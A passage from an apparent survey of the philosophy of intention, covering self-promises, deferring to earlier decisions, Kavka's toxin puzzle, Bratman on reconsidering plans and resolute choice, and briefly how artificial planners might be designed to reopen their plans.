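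Rosati likewise thinks that self-promises are important because they serve people's interest in having authority over themselves. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that people who make such promises put that authority "on the line". This fits someone who solemnly promises herself to stop drinking, but it less clearly fits someone who decides to have pasta for dinner.

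### Whether a self-promise gives a reason

Even if people can bind themselves by a promise until they release themselves from it, it does not follow that they have a reason to keep it. Muñoz concedes this, although he defends duties to oneself. Suppose Hobbes's sovereign has a reason not to break the law, and the law forbids littering. This gives him a reason against littering without first changing the law, but no reason against littering itself, since he could change the law and then litter.

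Muñoz bases this on a principle he calls Stability, which says that the force of a reason not to do something cannot depend on your not doing it. If choosing to break a promise to yourself automatically waives it, the promise is in force only until you choose to break it, so the promise cannot be a reason to keep it.

If the concert-goer promised herself that she would attend the concert, she would have a reason not to both leave the promise in force and fail to book. She could comply by booking or by releasing herself from the promise. This reason has the same structure as the wide-scope requirement. Under means-end coherence, she already had much the same choice without any promise, since she could either book or give up the concert.

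Schaab thinks Muñoz concedes too much. People appropriately blame each other for breaking duties, and it makes no sense to blame someone for doing what she had sufficient reason to do. Schaab imagines a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother mocks it, and then blames himself for doing something so undignified. If he owed it to himself not to destroy the painting, and destroying it released him from that duty, it is hard to see why he should blame himself.

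Schaab therefore denies that breaking a duty to oneself automatically waives it. If a release has to meet conditions like Kanygina's, Francis did not release himself, and the duty gave him a reason all along. Schofield compared a person with a waivable duty to herself to a prisoner who has the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that even this prisoner is somewhat restrained, and that the keys may be much harder to use than the comparison suggests.

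Schaab's view is the best case for thinking that a self-promise adds something to an intention. A person can drop an intention after a moment's thought, but Schaab holds that self-promises are not always so easy to get out of.

### Resolutions and ordinary intentions

Sun extends the comparison with promises to resolutions, which are intentions that people form to resist temptation. A resolution gives you assurance about what you will do, much as a promise gives other people that assurance. Sun argues that if promises give reasons because of the value of assurance, as T. M. Scanlon thinks, or because of people's interest in authority, as Owens thinks, resolutions should give reasons too.

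Sun also replies that nobody raises the bootstrapping objection against promises. If a bad promise can give someone a reason without creating a problem, so can a bad resolution. Suppose you resolve to watch television although you know you have more reason to work. Sun accepts that you now have a reason to watch, but says it will be too weak to make watching the better choice, because the resolution does not represent what you really stand for.

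The reply overlooks why it is acceptable for a foolish promise to create a reason. If you foolishly promise your friend an evening at a concert, the new reason comes from what you now owe her, and it would be unfair if you could ignore it because you had miscalculated. Nobody has a comparable complaint if you abandon a foolish resolution. Calling the reason weak doesn't help either, because a reason of any weight will change what a person ought to do if the other reasons are close enough, as in Cullity's example of the increasingly harmless drug.

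Sun's argument is also not meant to cover every intention. An intention to make pizza instead of pasta involves no temptation to resist, so Sun says it would be silly to call it a resolution. Most intentions therefore do not work like promises, even if resolutions do.

The concert-goer's decision would be a poor candidate for a binding promise to oneself anyway. Suppose she had solemnly promised herself that she would go. If a lazy failure to book does not count as a release, she has broken her promise, and this might seem to explain what is wrong with her. But she could properly release herself by thinking about Monday's meeting, since on reflection she believes that she should stay at home. She probably was not bound in the first place either. If a release counts only when she endorses it on reflection, the same should presumably be true of the promise, and she made this one against her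 own judgement. A foolish promise to a friend would still bind her because the friend would have a claim on her, but she made this promise only to herself.

In fact she only decided to go, as she might have decided to make pasta, and made no promise to herself. If she intended to make pasta but didn't bother to boil any water, she would be incoherent in the same way, and nobody would accuse her of breaking a promise.

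## Deferring to an earlier decision

Suppose someone decides in the morning to make pasta and boils the water that evening without reconsidering. She has made no promise and may lose nothing by changing her mind, but she may be relying on having already thought about dinner. Several philosophers think this kind of reliance explains the authority of decisions. People can deliberate when they have time, information and a clear head, and act on the result later without deliberating again.

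Ferrero calls deferring to an earlier decision a division of deliberative labour between a person's earlier and later selves. He thinks a decision gives the later self a special kind of reason to act, but only if she has grounds for relying on her earlier thinking.

### Effective but not manipulative

Ferrero sets two tests for any account of how decisions govern later conduct. A decision must be effective, meaning that it makes some difference when the time comes to act. It must also not manipulate the later self, who should act on the merits of the case and not on pressure her earlier self added.

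Incentives fail the second test because they are unrelated to the act's original merits. Ferrero adds that they work only if they bootstrap. Suppose you decide to take an early train to an interview, and bet a friend $100 that you will. The bet is meant to overcome an irrational change of mind, so it has to be large enough to move you when you no longer see the point of going. But a bet that large will move you just as strongly if you have changed your mind for a good reason.

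Some incentives to keep a decision are less direct than a bet. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, discuss Sarah Paul's suggestion that breaking even an arbitrary decision has an indirect drawback. It gives you evidence that your decisions do not settle what you do, which makes them less useful for resisting temptation. Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine deciding at breakfast to have an avocado burrito at a restaurant for lunch because it would be delicious. It would be odd if you were then eating it partly to protect your capacity to make effective decisions, as Paul's suggestion implies.

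### Reasons to disregard other reasons

Ferrero adapts the idea of an exclusionary reason, which Raz introduced to explain authority in general. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons, and it is not weighed against them. For example, when a referee sends a footballer off, the player is not supposed to weigh the decision against how badly his team needs him.

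Raz also describes *protected* reasons, which combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. On Ferrero's account, a decision normally gives you a reason with the greatest possible protection. You have a reason to act as you decided and a reason to disregard everything else that bears on the choice.

Deferring to an earlier decision avoids counting an act's merits twice, once directly and again through the decision, because the decision stands in for the merits while you rely on it. If someone asks why you are on the early train, you can point to your earlier deliberation, even if you have forgotten the details. Deciding is not manipulative, because it adds nothing to the original case for the train.

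It is harder to see how the decision makes a difference if you may rely on it only when you would reach the same conclusion anyway. Ferrero replies that it mainly affects *how* you come to act, by sparing you from deliberating again. It can also affect what you do, if you are now too tired or rushed to reach the conclusion you reached before. He accepts that people who could always deliberate perfectly on the spot would not need to decide in advance. They could still make long-term plans, because they could count on reaching the right conclusion at each stage.

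### When to rely on an earlier decision

The simplest version of Ferrero's condition is that you may rely on a decision if you are warranted in believing that fresh deliberation would lead you to the same conclusion. But this would make decisions useless just when people need them most, since someone who is exhausted may expect to deliberate badly. He therefore asks what she would conclude under conditions as good as the earlier ones. Assuming she remembers the decision correctly, she may rely on it if:

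- she was not irrational or akratic when she made it;
- her conditions for deliberating were good enough then and have not improved since;
- she deliberated from the standpoint she has now, with the same basic concerns and values; and
- she can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated under equally good conditions, without any irrationality she may now suffer from.

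The condition about values prevents an earlier self from imposing her concerns on a later self who does not share them. If a student decides to become a missionary and then loses her faith, it does not matter how carefully she made the decision. *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves* likewise argues that authority over one's future self requires a shared normative perspective.

The concert-goer fails the first condition because her decision was akratic. She had judged that she should stay at home, so she cannot treat her decision to go as a reliable verdict on whether to go. On this account, her decision gives her no reason to book a ticket, and her incoherence needs a different explanation.

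Made-up figures can show when deferring makes sense. Suppose you can travel to your interview on a direct train or on a faster one with a tight connection. On Sunday evening you study the timetables and choose the direct train. You are 90 per cent likely to get such choices right on a Sunday evening, but only 70 per cent likely at six on Tuesday morning, when you are half awake. Taking the better train is worth 20 more than the worse one, and deliberating again would lose you 1 in time and worry.

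| Situation on Tuesday | Chance that Sunday's choice is right | Chance that a fresh choice would be right | Value of deferring | Value of deliberating again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are half awake | 90% | 70% | 18 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| You are as alert as on Sunday | 90% | 90% | 18 | 18 − 1 = 17 |
| You are slightly better placed than on Sunday | 90% | 94% | 18 | 18.8 − 1 = 17.8 |
| You are much better placed than on Sunday | 90% | 98% | 18 | 19.6 − 1 = 18.6 |
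| You are half awake, but hear that part of the line is closed | 50% | 70% | 10 | 14 − 1 = 13 |

Deliberating again is worthwhile only if the improvement in your reliability, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds what you lose by doing it. Here your reliability would have to rise by more than five percentage points.

Suppose you check Sunday's choice by deliberating again on Tuesday, while half awake, and now favour the train with the connection. If the two trains seemed equally likely to be better beforehand, and your errors on the two days are independent, the chance that you were right on Sunday and wrong on Tuesday is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When the two answers differ, Sunday's is therefore right about 79 per cent of the time (0.27 ÷ 0.34), so you should still take the direct train.

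In the third row, deferring is still slightly better even though your conditions for deliberating have improved. This does not quite fit Ferrero's second condition, which counts only relevant improvements, meaning those that would affect your conclusion. A rise from 90 to 94 per cent would sometimes affect it. Perhaps the condition should also allow for the time and effort of deliberating again.

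The last row shows how new information can deprive a decision of its authority. Ferrero thinks that only some new considerations do this, because people often have to stop deliberating before they have considered everything relevant. If you decided on Sunday not to bother with the weather forecast, hearing one on Tuesday does not automatically justify deliberating again, because you already judged that you could do without it. The closure is different because it makes it much less likely that you chose the right train.

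You can also look into a possible problem without reconsidering your decision. Suppose you hear a rumour that the line is closed, check it, and find that it is about another line. You can still take the direct train because of what you decided on Sunday.

### Reason or evidence

Ferrero's account handles Broome's example of the trip to Paris well once you have discovered your mistake. The decision loses its authority because you now know that your earlier deliberation was faulty. If you had made a bet, you would still stand to lose the money by changing your mind, but an exclusionary reason no longer holds you to the decision once you find that you were not entitled to it.

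The account is less clear about the period before you discover the mistake. During that time you may be warranted in relying on the decision, so it can look as though miscalculating has given you a reason to go to Paris. Ferrero accepts that people sometimes get stuck with bad decisions, and says they could avoid this only by checking so often that deciding in advance would be pointless. He adds that someone may be justified, from her own point of view, in relying on a decision and still be open to criticism because the decision was incorrect.

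This puts you in much the same position as Cullity's misinformed patient, for whom it is rational to take the lethal drug although there is no reason to take it. If reasons are facts that count in favour of an act, your decision to go to Paris is only misleading evidence that you have sufficient reason to go.

Sound decisions are probably best seen as evidence too. Your decision on Sunday is a sign that the direct train is better, much as a thermometer reading is a sign that it is cold outside. The cold is a reason to wear a coat, and the reading is not a further reason. If you had Sunday's whole argument in mind on Tuesday and knew it was correct, having made the decision would add nothing to the case for the direct train. The time and effort of deliberating again do give you a reason not to reopen the question, but you would have that reason whichever train you had chosen.

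Ferrero himself says that the grounds for relying on a decision are evidential, though he still describes the decision as giving a reason. The protection he describes may also follow from the decision's being evidence. If you accept a verdict based on the timetables and then add the timetables to it, you count them twice.

Treating decisions as evidence also helps with the case of the man who intends to poison his uncle. He may have planned the murder carefully, still have the same values, and rightly expect to decide on it again. Unless his wickedness is itself a form of irrationality, he seems to meet all four conditions. If meeting them gave him a genuine reason, he would have a reason to poison his uncle. Ferrero can answer that relying on a decision passes on whatever justification the original deliberation provided, and that the poisoner's deliberation provided none.

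### Authority over oneself

Verbeek thinks that philosophers worry too much about bootstrapping. In *On the Normativity of Intentions*, he argues that intentions sometimes create new reasons, and that this is no more troubling than laws doing so. If a parliament has genuine authority, the fact that it passed a law is a reason to obey, whatever the law's merits. Raz calls such reasons content-independent. Within the limits of its authority, a parliament has some discretion. For example, it may be able to choose among several rates of sales tax, and citizens will have a reason to pay whichever it chooses.

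Verbeek compares an intention to a doctor's prescription. Suppose your doctor diagnoses migraine and prescribes sumatriptan. Her prescription is a reason to take it because she knows more than you do about your condition. She has some discretion, so you would still have a reason to follow her advice even if another drug were slightly better for you. But if she prescribed large daily doses of heroin, her prescription would have no authority.

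He thinks people can have this kind of authority over themselves. Telephone companies used to call him at dinnertime to persuade him to change provider. He could not judge their offers properly while he was cooking and feeding his children, so he decided not to do such business over the phone. His reason for refusing now is that he made this decision under better conditions, even if a particular offer is good. If he had decided to throw the phone out of the window the next time a company called, that decision would have given him no reason to do it.

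On this view, an intention gives a reason only if the person was better placed to judge when she formed it and stayed within the limits of her authority. This excludes the plan to poison an uncle. It presumably also excludes the concert-goer's decision, since she was no better placed to judge when she made it.

Verbeek and Ferrero would give similar advice about most decisions, but Verbeek thinks a decision has weight. He says he would need a better offer to change provider than if he had never made the decision. He also says a doctor's prescription keeps some weight even when a second opinion overrules it. That is sensible if either doctor might be wrong. But once you know the first doctor was reading another patient's notes, her prescription should count for nothing. If a decision kept some weight after you had found the error behind it, your miscalculation would again give you a reason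 to go to Paris. If it kept none, the decision would be hard to distinguish from evidence.

His other main example is more persuasive. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Alice and Bill. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Alice if it lands heads and to Bill if it lands tails. It lands heads, so she now has a reason, based on fairness, to give the treat to Alice. She would have had a reason to give it to Bill if she had assigned the sides the other way round, so her decision is part of the reason and not just evidence of one.

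But the decision is only part of the reason, because it matters only if there is also a reason to treat the children fairly. This agrees with Cullity's view that a decision is never the whole of a reason. The example also involves other people's claims, which most private decisions do not. Verbeek himself doubts that a person's selves at different times can coordinate as separate people can, because the later self cannot influence what the earlier one does.

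### Trust and entitlement

People following through on a decision rarely check whether they were in a good position to make it. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, describes them as trusting the self that formed the intention. He denies that this makes them act blindly, since they were already attending to their reasons when they deliberated and need not do so again unless they reopen the question. On his view, an intention has authority over later action because people presume that their earlier self deserves this trust.

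Trusting a decision is different from having a good reason not to reconsider it. Hinchman shows this with a variation on Kavka's puzzle about being paid to intend to drink a toxin, in which you also have to prepare an important lecture on the day you would drink it. Thinking about the toxin again would distract you, and the distraction would be worse for you than the illness, which would not begin until after the lecture. You can therefore expect that not reconsidering will be reasonable and that you will not regret keeping to the plan.

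Hinchman once thought that you could form the intention to drink the toxin in this case, but he changed his mind. It would be reasonable for you not to reopen the question, but that is no reason to think that *drinking the toxin* is sensible. If you did reopen it, you would see at once that you had no reason to drink.

The figures for the trains have the same limitation. If deliberating again cost 10 instead of 1, deferring would be better even in the last row, by 10 to 4, although Sunday's choice is by then no better than a coin toss. It would then make sense to go along with the decision because deliberating again costs too much, even though you have no grounds for trusting the decision.

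Ferrero agrees that people should rely on an earlier self only if she is trustworthy, but objects that Hinchman has not explained what makes her trustworthy. The objection is fair, and Ferrero tries to answer it with his four conditions. But Hinchman's account seems closer to how people usually think. They do not look for evidence that they deliberated well last week, although they may stop trusting a decision if they remember that they were drunk when they made it. In *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), Hinchman says the difficult part is reopening deliberation when, and only when, the earlier self is untrustworthy enough to require it. Ferrero also allows people to accept their decisions by default if they watch for obvious signs that something was wrong, so the two views may differ little in practice.

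Matthew Heeney proposes that someone who rationally decides to do something is *entitled* to do it when the time comes. On his view, the decision preserves the justification her deliberation gave her without adding a new reason to act. Similarly, if you work out a sum and later remember only the answer, you are still justified in believing it, although remembering it is not further proof that it is correct.

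This is an attractive way to avoid bootstrapping, because a decision can preserve only the justification that was there to begin with. The concert-goer's deliberation did not support going, so her decision preserves nothing that would support booking a ticket. Heeney's view explains why a person is entitled to carry out a sound decision without deliberating again. But being entitled to act is different from being required to, and it is less clear that the view explains what is wrong with someone who still has the intention and neglects to act on it.

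### Whether there was a problem to solve

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think that Ferrero's second test, which is to explain how an earlier self can control a later one without manipulating her, rests on a confusion. They argue that the worry about manipulation makes sense only if we treat the two selves as different agents, since nobody is manipulating you when you act on your own freely formed intention. But the earlier self can decide for the later one only if they are the same agent. Otherwise, she could only advise or command her. If we consistently treat a person as one agent who exists over time, the puzzle disappears. You are autonomous when you eat the burrito because you are the person who decided to eat it.

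Nefsky and Tenenbaum also argue that Ferrero's conditions do not fit ordinary decisions. By noon you probably know better than you did at breakfast what you would enjoy for lunch, and you may know that you often change your mind when you reconsider. So you would fail his conditions, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with going to Taco Hut without reconsidering. Reconsidering on the way also seems fine, since, as they point out, thinking about lunch may be no worse a use of your mind than humming "The Wheels on the Bus".

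Ferrero can reply that he is describing a standard that everyday conduct only approximates. He allows people to act out of habit when they do not mind whether they are exercising rational control at that moment, and lunch may be such a case. The figures similarly suggest that when little is at stake and deliberating again takes almost no effort, it hardly matters whether you do it.

A more serious objection is that Ferrero makes acting on a decision too much like taking expert advice. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe a case that really is like this. You decide in the park to sign up for Tai Chi classes, and then a stray baseball knocks you unconscious. When you wake up, you have forgotten the decision and no longer have the intention. If you later remember having decided, but not why, and sign up because of this, you are treating your earlier self as an adviser. Normally the intention persists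 and leads you to act, and you don't need to infer anything from having formed it.

This seems right, and it shows that the evidence a decision provides cannot fully explain how intentions work. A colleague's note recommending the direct train might be as good evidence as your own decision on Sunday. But you could ignore the note without being incoherent, whereas you could not coherently intend to take the direct train while refusing to take a step you knew was necessary.

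Still, you cannot tell whether to rely on a decision just by knowing that it was yours. When Smith decides, while drunk, to go to France and become a famous racing driver, the decision is his own, and he may be acting on his own intention if he goes to the airport the next morning. But he should still reconsider, and Ferrero's conditions explain why. Nefsky and Tenenbaum can accept this, because they claim only that we can explain how people can act autonomously on their earlier decisions without appealing to reasons that those decisions give. They do not claim to have shown that decisions never give reasons.

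## When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

Suppose you decide on Sunday to take the direct train to your interview. By Tuesday you no longer intend to, although you have learned nothing new and have not thought about it since. Your intentions were coherent at each moment, so if something went wrong, rationality must require people to keep their intentions over time as well as to make them fit together at any one time.

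### Repudiating an intention

In his 2001 essay, Broome held that you are required to carry out an intention unless you deliberately repudiate it, as Abraham may do at the foot of the mountain. Merely losing the intention does not release you from this requirement. His *Précis* (2015) of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* gives a later version of the requirement, which is that you must not drop an intention without reconsidering it.

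Del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, discusses an exact rule for when to keep an intention. If you intended earlier to do something, rationality requires that you now either still intend to do it or are considering whether to do it, unless a "cancelling event" has occurred in between. Such an event occurs if you die, come to believe that you have already done the thing or cannot do it, or consider whether to do it.

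You can meet Broome's requirement either by keeping your intention or by reconsidering it. He includes the second option to prevent bootstrapping. You cannot change on Tuesday what you intended on Sunday, so without that option you could meet the requirement only by keeping the intention. Broome would then have to accept that Sunday's decision gave you a reason to keep it.

Del Corral objects that the formula makes forgetting irrational. Suppose you decide to watch the last episode of *Breaking Bad* tonight, but on the way to work you slip, hit your head, and forget your decision. You may be annoyed the next day, but forgetting was something that happened to you. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, adds the case of a driver who will pass fifty junctions where either road is equally good. Deciding at the wheel tires him, so he makes all fifty decisions in advance, expecting to forget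 roughly ten of them. If forgetting were irrational, and he had a reason to avoid irrationality, he would have some reason not to decide in advance, which is hard to believe.

Del Corral also denies that you may drop an intention merely because you have considered it. If you plan to tidy your desk but are interrupted while wondering whether you have time, you have only suspended your plan. On this view, rationality requires you to try to do what you intend when the time comes, but you can always remove this requirement by deciding not to do it.

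Ferrero has a more basic objection to Broome's 2001 account. If you may always repudiate an intention, it is unclear why it should bind you until you do. Calling this a requirement of rationality only restates the fact that intentions seem to have authority. Broome also says that, as a causal matter, people usually keep their intentions until they carry them out, and that otherwise they could never finish anything that takes time. But then an intention might work like a lit fuse, and you would exercise rational control only by putting it out.

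The comparison with a fuse is a little unfair, because a person carrying out a plan usually notices when something goes wrong. But Ferrero is right that people can have a useful tendency to keep their intentions without being required to keep them.

Such a requirement is hard to state without bootstrapping. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, considers the simple rule that if you intended to do something, you ought to go on intending it. That rule would apply even if you no longer saw any good grounds for doing it. We could restrict it to people who still believe they have good grounds, but then that belief alone would make the intention rational, and the earlier intention would add nothing.

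In *Diachronic Structural Rationality* (2014), Ferrero concludes that the structure of a person's mind supports little more than a ban on arbitrarily rejecting attitudes she has retained. His own rule is that if you are short of time to deliberate and think an intention is still warranted, you should keep it unless you switch to something you think is equally well supported. This rule fits his account of deferring to an earlier decision.

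### Habits of reconsideration

Bratman starts from the more practical question of when to reconsider a plan. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. You have to reconsider if you learn that the theatre has closed, but not if you learn that the play is even better than you thought. It is less clear what to do if the tickets cost more than you expected, or if you discover on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report based on what you believe so far. This comparison suggests that you should revise an intention whenever your beliefs change in a way that matters.

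Bratman replies that reconsidering has drawbacks, as it did with the two trains, and here you may also have arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the drawbacks amount to 6. Reconsidering would then be worthwhile if the quartet were better than the play by 10, but not if it were better by only 4.

You usually cannot tell which case you are in without doing much of the thinking you hoped to avoid. Bratman points out that people seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate, and instead rely on habits that make them notice some changes and ignore others. He therefore starts by assessing the habit, which is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of your rational desires is good enough. A particular failure to reconsider is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit. If you also had good reason to form the intention,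 it is reasonable to carry it out.

Suppose that on 90 out of 100 such evenings the alternative is better by 4, and on the other ten it is better by 10. Someone who always reconsidered would lose 2 on each of the 90 evenings and gain 4 on each of the ten, leaving her 140 worse off than someone who never did. Never reconsidering is the better habit, although it leads to the worse choice on ten evenings.

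Habits of reconsidering plans also affect coordination. If you know that a friend rarely reopens her plans, you will be more willing to arrange lunch with her. Someone starting a long book can make sacrifices for it more easily if she knows that she won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to reconsider it.

### Rule-worship

But if you can see that it is one of the ten evenings and still refuse to reconsider, you resemble Millgram's plan-worshipper. That comparison draws on the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, in which he called such rigid rule-following superstitious "rule-worship".

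Bratman restricts his two-level approach to less obvious cases, where habits determine what is reasonable. If it is obvious to you that reconsidering would be worth the trouble, and you have no special reason to distrust your own judgement, he thinks you must reconsider, whatever your habits. He doesn't claim that good habits always include an exception for obvious cases, because habits without the exception might sometimes have better results.

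This gives sensible advice about the theatre. But it means that Bratman does not let long-term results settle everything. He restricts the approach because a reflective person seeks a justification both for her habits and for each of her acts. She cannot easily endorse a habit for its results while ignoring an overwhelming case, also based on results, against following it now.

### A million dollars for an intention

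The restriction matters most when a person benefits from having an intention, whether or not she carries it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink.

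Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of that illness. Your gains and losses are then as follows.

| | You drink the toxin | You do not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| You intended at midnight to drink it | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not intend to drink it | −$10,000 | $0 |

You would gladly drink the toxin for the money, but nothing you do in the afternoon affects whether you get it. Whether or not you get the money, drinking leaves you $10,000 worse off. You can see this before midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

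The contract forbids tricks such as visiting a hypnotist or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka allows that promising yourself to drink might help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, but he assumes you don't have this unusual trait.

Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. In his toxin puzzle, a million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational people could not form this intention simply by deciding to.

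The puzzle bears on bootstrapping. If intending to drink gave you a reason worth more than $10,000, you could foresee that in the afternoon you would have most reason to drink, and so form the intention without difficulty. This seems like cheating, which suggests that intentions do not give reasons that strong.

### Being resolute

A smaller bribe may seem to support the opposite conclusion. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes an example from Howard Sobel (not Raz's critic David Sobel). Someone gives you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and you may keep the nickel whether or not you hand it over. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form this intention. But rational people do not intend to do irrational things, so handing over the pencil must have become rational, although it was a slight nuisance with nothing in its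 favour.

In another of his examples, you accept $30 now to mow someone's lawn while he is away for ten weeks. This example is less helpful because the owner is relying on you and you owe him the work. The pencil example avoids that complication, but the nuisance is so small that you might hand over the pencil without asking whether you still had a reason to. If you had to consider that question, it is not clear that you could form the intention.

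David Gauthier gave a general account of such cases. Mintoff quotes his view that it can be rational to commit to an act, and later to perform it even if something else would then be better for you, provided you expect performing it to leave you better off than if you had made no commitment. MacIntosh (2022) summarises him as holding that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. On this account, you should drink the toxin, because $990,000 is better than nothing.

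Under this condition, Gauthier's view gives you no reason to continue with Broome's mistaken trip to Paris once you notice the mistake, because going leaves you worse off than if you had never decided to go. But his view still allows an intention to justify an act that has nothing else in its favour when the time comes. Howard Sobel suggested that an orthodox critic might call this magic.

Mintoff hopes to defend a view like Gauthier's, partly by showing that the alternatives fail. One alternative is that a decision makes an act rational by making it psychologically impossible to do anything else. Mintoff replies that such a state would not be an intention, since you could not reconsider it and would not use it to work out what to do next. This is a good objection, but ruling out rival explanations helps Gauthier only if deciding to drink the toxin, or to hand over the pencil, really does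 make it rational to do so.

Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion from Bratman's own theory. He recommends being a "resolute chooser", who adopts the plan to drink the toxin and then sticks to it. Bratman values stable plans because they help a person coordinate with her later selves, and McClennen argues that the toxin case is a coordination problem of this kind. People who stick to their plans would win the million.

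Bratman answers that this argument needs the two-level approach without his restriction. In the afternoon it will be obvious to you that drinking is silly, so he thinks you should reconsider. McClennen has shown that you would be better off as the sort of person who drinks, but it does not follow that drinking is worthwhile. Similarly, a good habit of locking the front door does not give you a reason to lock it on the day you move out.

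### Regret and temptation

Bratman still wanted to allow people to stick to plans against their present preferences in some cases. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he contrasts the toxin case with cases of temptation. In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes Bratman's example of Ann, which is much like the one about wine at a party. Ann cannot concentrate on her book after dinner if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, and again later in the evening, she prefers having one beer and reading her book, but after the first beer she always prefers a second.

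A "sophisticated" planner, in Bratman's terms, plans to do only what she expects to prefer when the time comes. If Ann were this kind of planner, she could not plan to have just one beer, because she knows she will want another. A resolute planner carries out any plan that was best when she adopted it, as long as nothing unexpected happens, so she stops at one beer but also drinks the toxin.

Bratman's no-regret condition is meant to separate the two cases. According to lecture notes on his essay (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009), it requires that, at the end of the plan, you would be glad if you had stuck to it and would regret it if you had not.

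| | The toxin | The second beer |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated planner | Cannot intend to drink it | Cannot plan to refuse it |
| Resolute planner | Drinks it | Refuses it |
| No-regret condition | Does not support drinking it | Supports refusing it |

Alberts objects that someone who accepts the no-regret condition knows in advance that she will not drink the toxin, and so cannot intend to drink it. This is true, but it counts against the condition only if a theory of rationality has to let her win the money. Del Corral suggests instead that ignoring such a rule is imprudent, not irrational. Bratman later tried to explain the condition's force by appealing to agency and self-governance. Hinchman (2017) argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that the regret that matters is more specific, and concerns whether you can trust your earlier self to speak for you.

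Richard Holton thinks it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution to resist temptation, even if reconsidering would lead you to give it up. Ann should therefore avoid reconsidering her resolution at dinner. Bratman's condition can help her even if she does reconsider, because she can take into account how she will feel later.

Rationality can forbid someone to reconsider a plan only up to a point. Del Corral gives the example of a dieter who is looking at a piece of cake and expects her judgement to shift. She would be unwise to reconsider the diet then. But if she were never permitted to reconsider it, her decision to diet would bind her however foolish it was, and the bootstrapping problem would return.

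Tenenbaum thinks Holton's view stretches the limits of coherent agency. If Ann knows that beer makes her a worse judge of how to spend the evening, she has an ordinary reason to rely on her earlier judgement, just as someone who is bad at addition has a reason to trust a friend's calculation. We need a special rule against reconsidering only if she does not think her present judgement is any less reliable. In that case, the rule would require her to ignore considerations simply because they might convince her, and it is hard to see why she should accept it.

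### Artificial planners

Bratman thinks the unrestricted approach may be suitable for designing machines. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed an architecture for an artificial planner with limited time and computing power. The planner's existing plans filter out options that conflict with them, so it doesn't have to compare every possibility. The designers also have to specify a "filter override mechanism", which determines when a new option is important enough to reopen a plan.

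In 1992 Bratman conjectured that the designers of a machine could choose whichever general strategy for reconsidering plans works well enough in the long run. The strategy might include an exception for cases where the machine should obviously reconsider, but only if the exception improved the results. It might even make the machine a resolute chooser. The designers would not be guilty of rule-worship, because they would be judging only the strategy and would not have to justify each of the machine's acts to themselves.

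This assumes that the designers do all the reflecting. If a machine could judge both its habits and its particular acts by their results, it would be a reflective agent in Bratman's sense, and Smart's problem would arise for it too. The designers might still have good reason to make it stick to its plans, but that would not give the machine a reason to carry out a plan when it could see that stopping would be better, just as a good reason to become resolute is not a reason to drink the toxin.

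### Doing without requirements on intentions

Tenenbaum doubts that plans for the future bring any rational requirements of their own. On his view, which he calls minimalism, requirements apply to what people are doing now and to their judgements about what is worth doing. His model of practical incoherence is someone who repairs a water pipe with one hand while making holes in it with the other. He thinks a conflict between plans matters only if it leads, or threatens to lead, to this kind of incoherence.

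He imagines deciding to take a holiday in December, finding several destinations equally good, and settling on Paris. A few days later he buys a nonrefundable ticket. Before he settles on Paris, his judgement that he should go somewhere explains why he has to choose. Once he has the ticket, the money he has spent explains why he should not switch. So his intention could make a difference of its own only during the days in between, when he would lose nothing by switching to London.

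Tenenbaum argues that deciding early is useful even if a person could change his mind for no reason, because intentions normally persist. A driver who has already chosen a road does not have to think while impatient drivers wait behind him. This persistence is the causal inertia that Ferrero complained of, but Tenenbaum thinks it is enough to make intentions useful.

Changing your mind can also waste money. Larry is choosing between playing football for Barcelona and staying at home with his children. Neither option is better, and a $200 difference would not make either one better. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. The next day, for no particular reason, he decides to stay at home instead, which requires a $200 instructional DVD. Like Abraham, he has made two permissible choices and ended up worse off than he needed to be.

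Tenenbaum changes the story to test whether Larry's mistake was abandoning his intention. In the new version, Larry mishears his cousin on the phone, thinks that the team has dropped him, and gives up football. His cousin calls back to correct the misunderstanding, but Larry decides, without further thought, to stay at home. He has wasted the same $200 and seems just as foolish as before. But he was right to give up football when he thought it was impossible, so he broke no requirement to keep that intention.

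Tenenbaum suggests that Larry seems irrational because we imagine him going on like this, losing $200 each time until he is poor. That pattern would be irrational, but it doesn't follow that each change of mind is. Similarly, accepting every drink you are offered at a party would be a mistake, but that doesn't mean you have to refuse them all.

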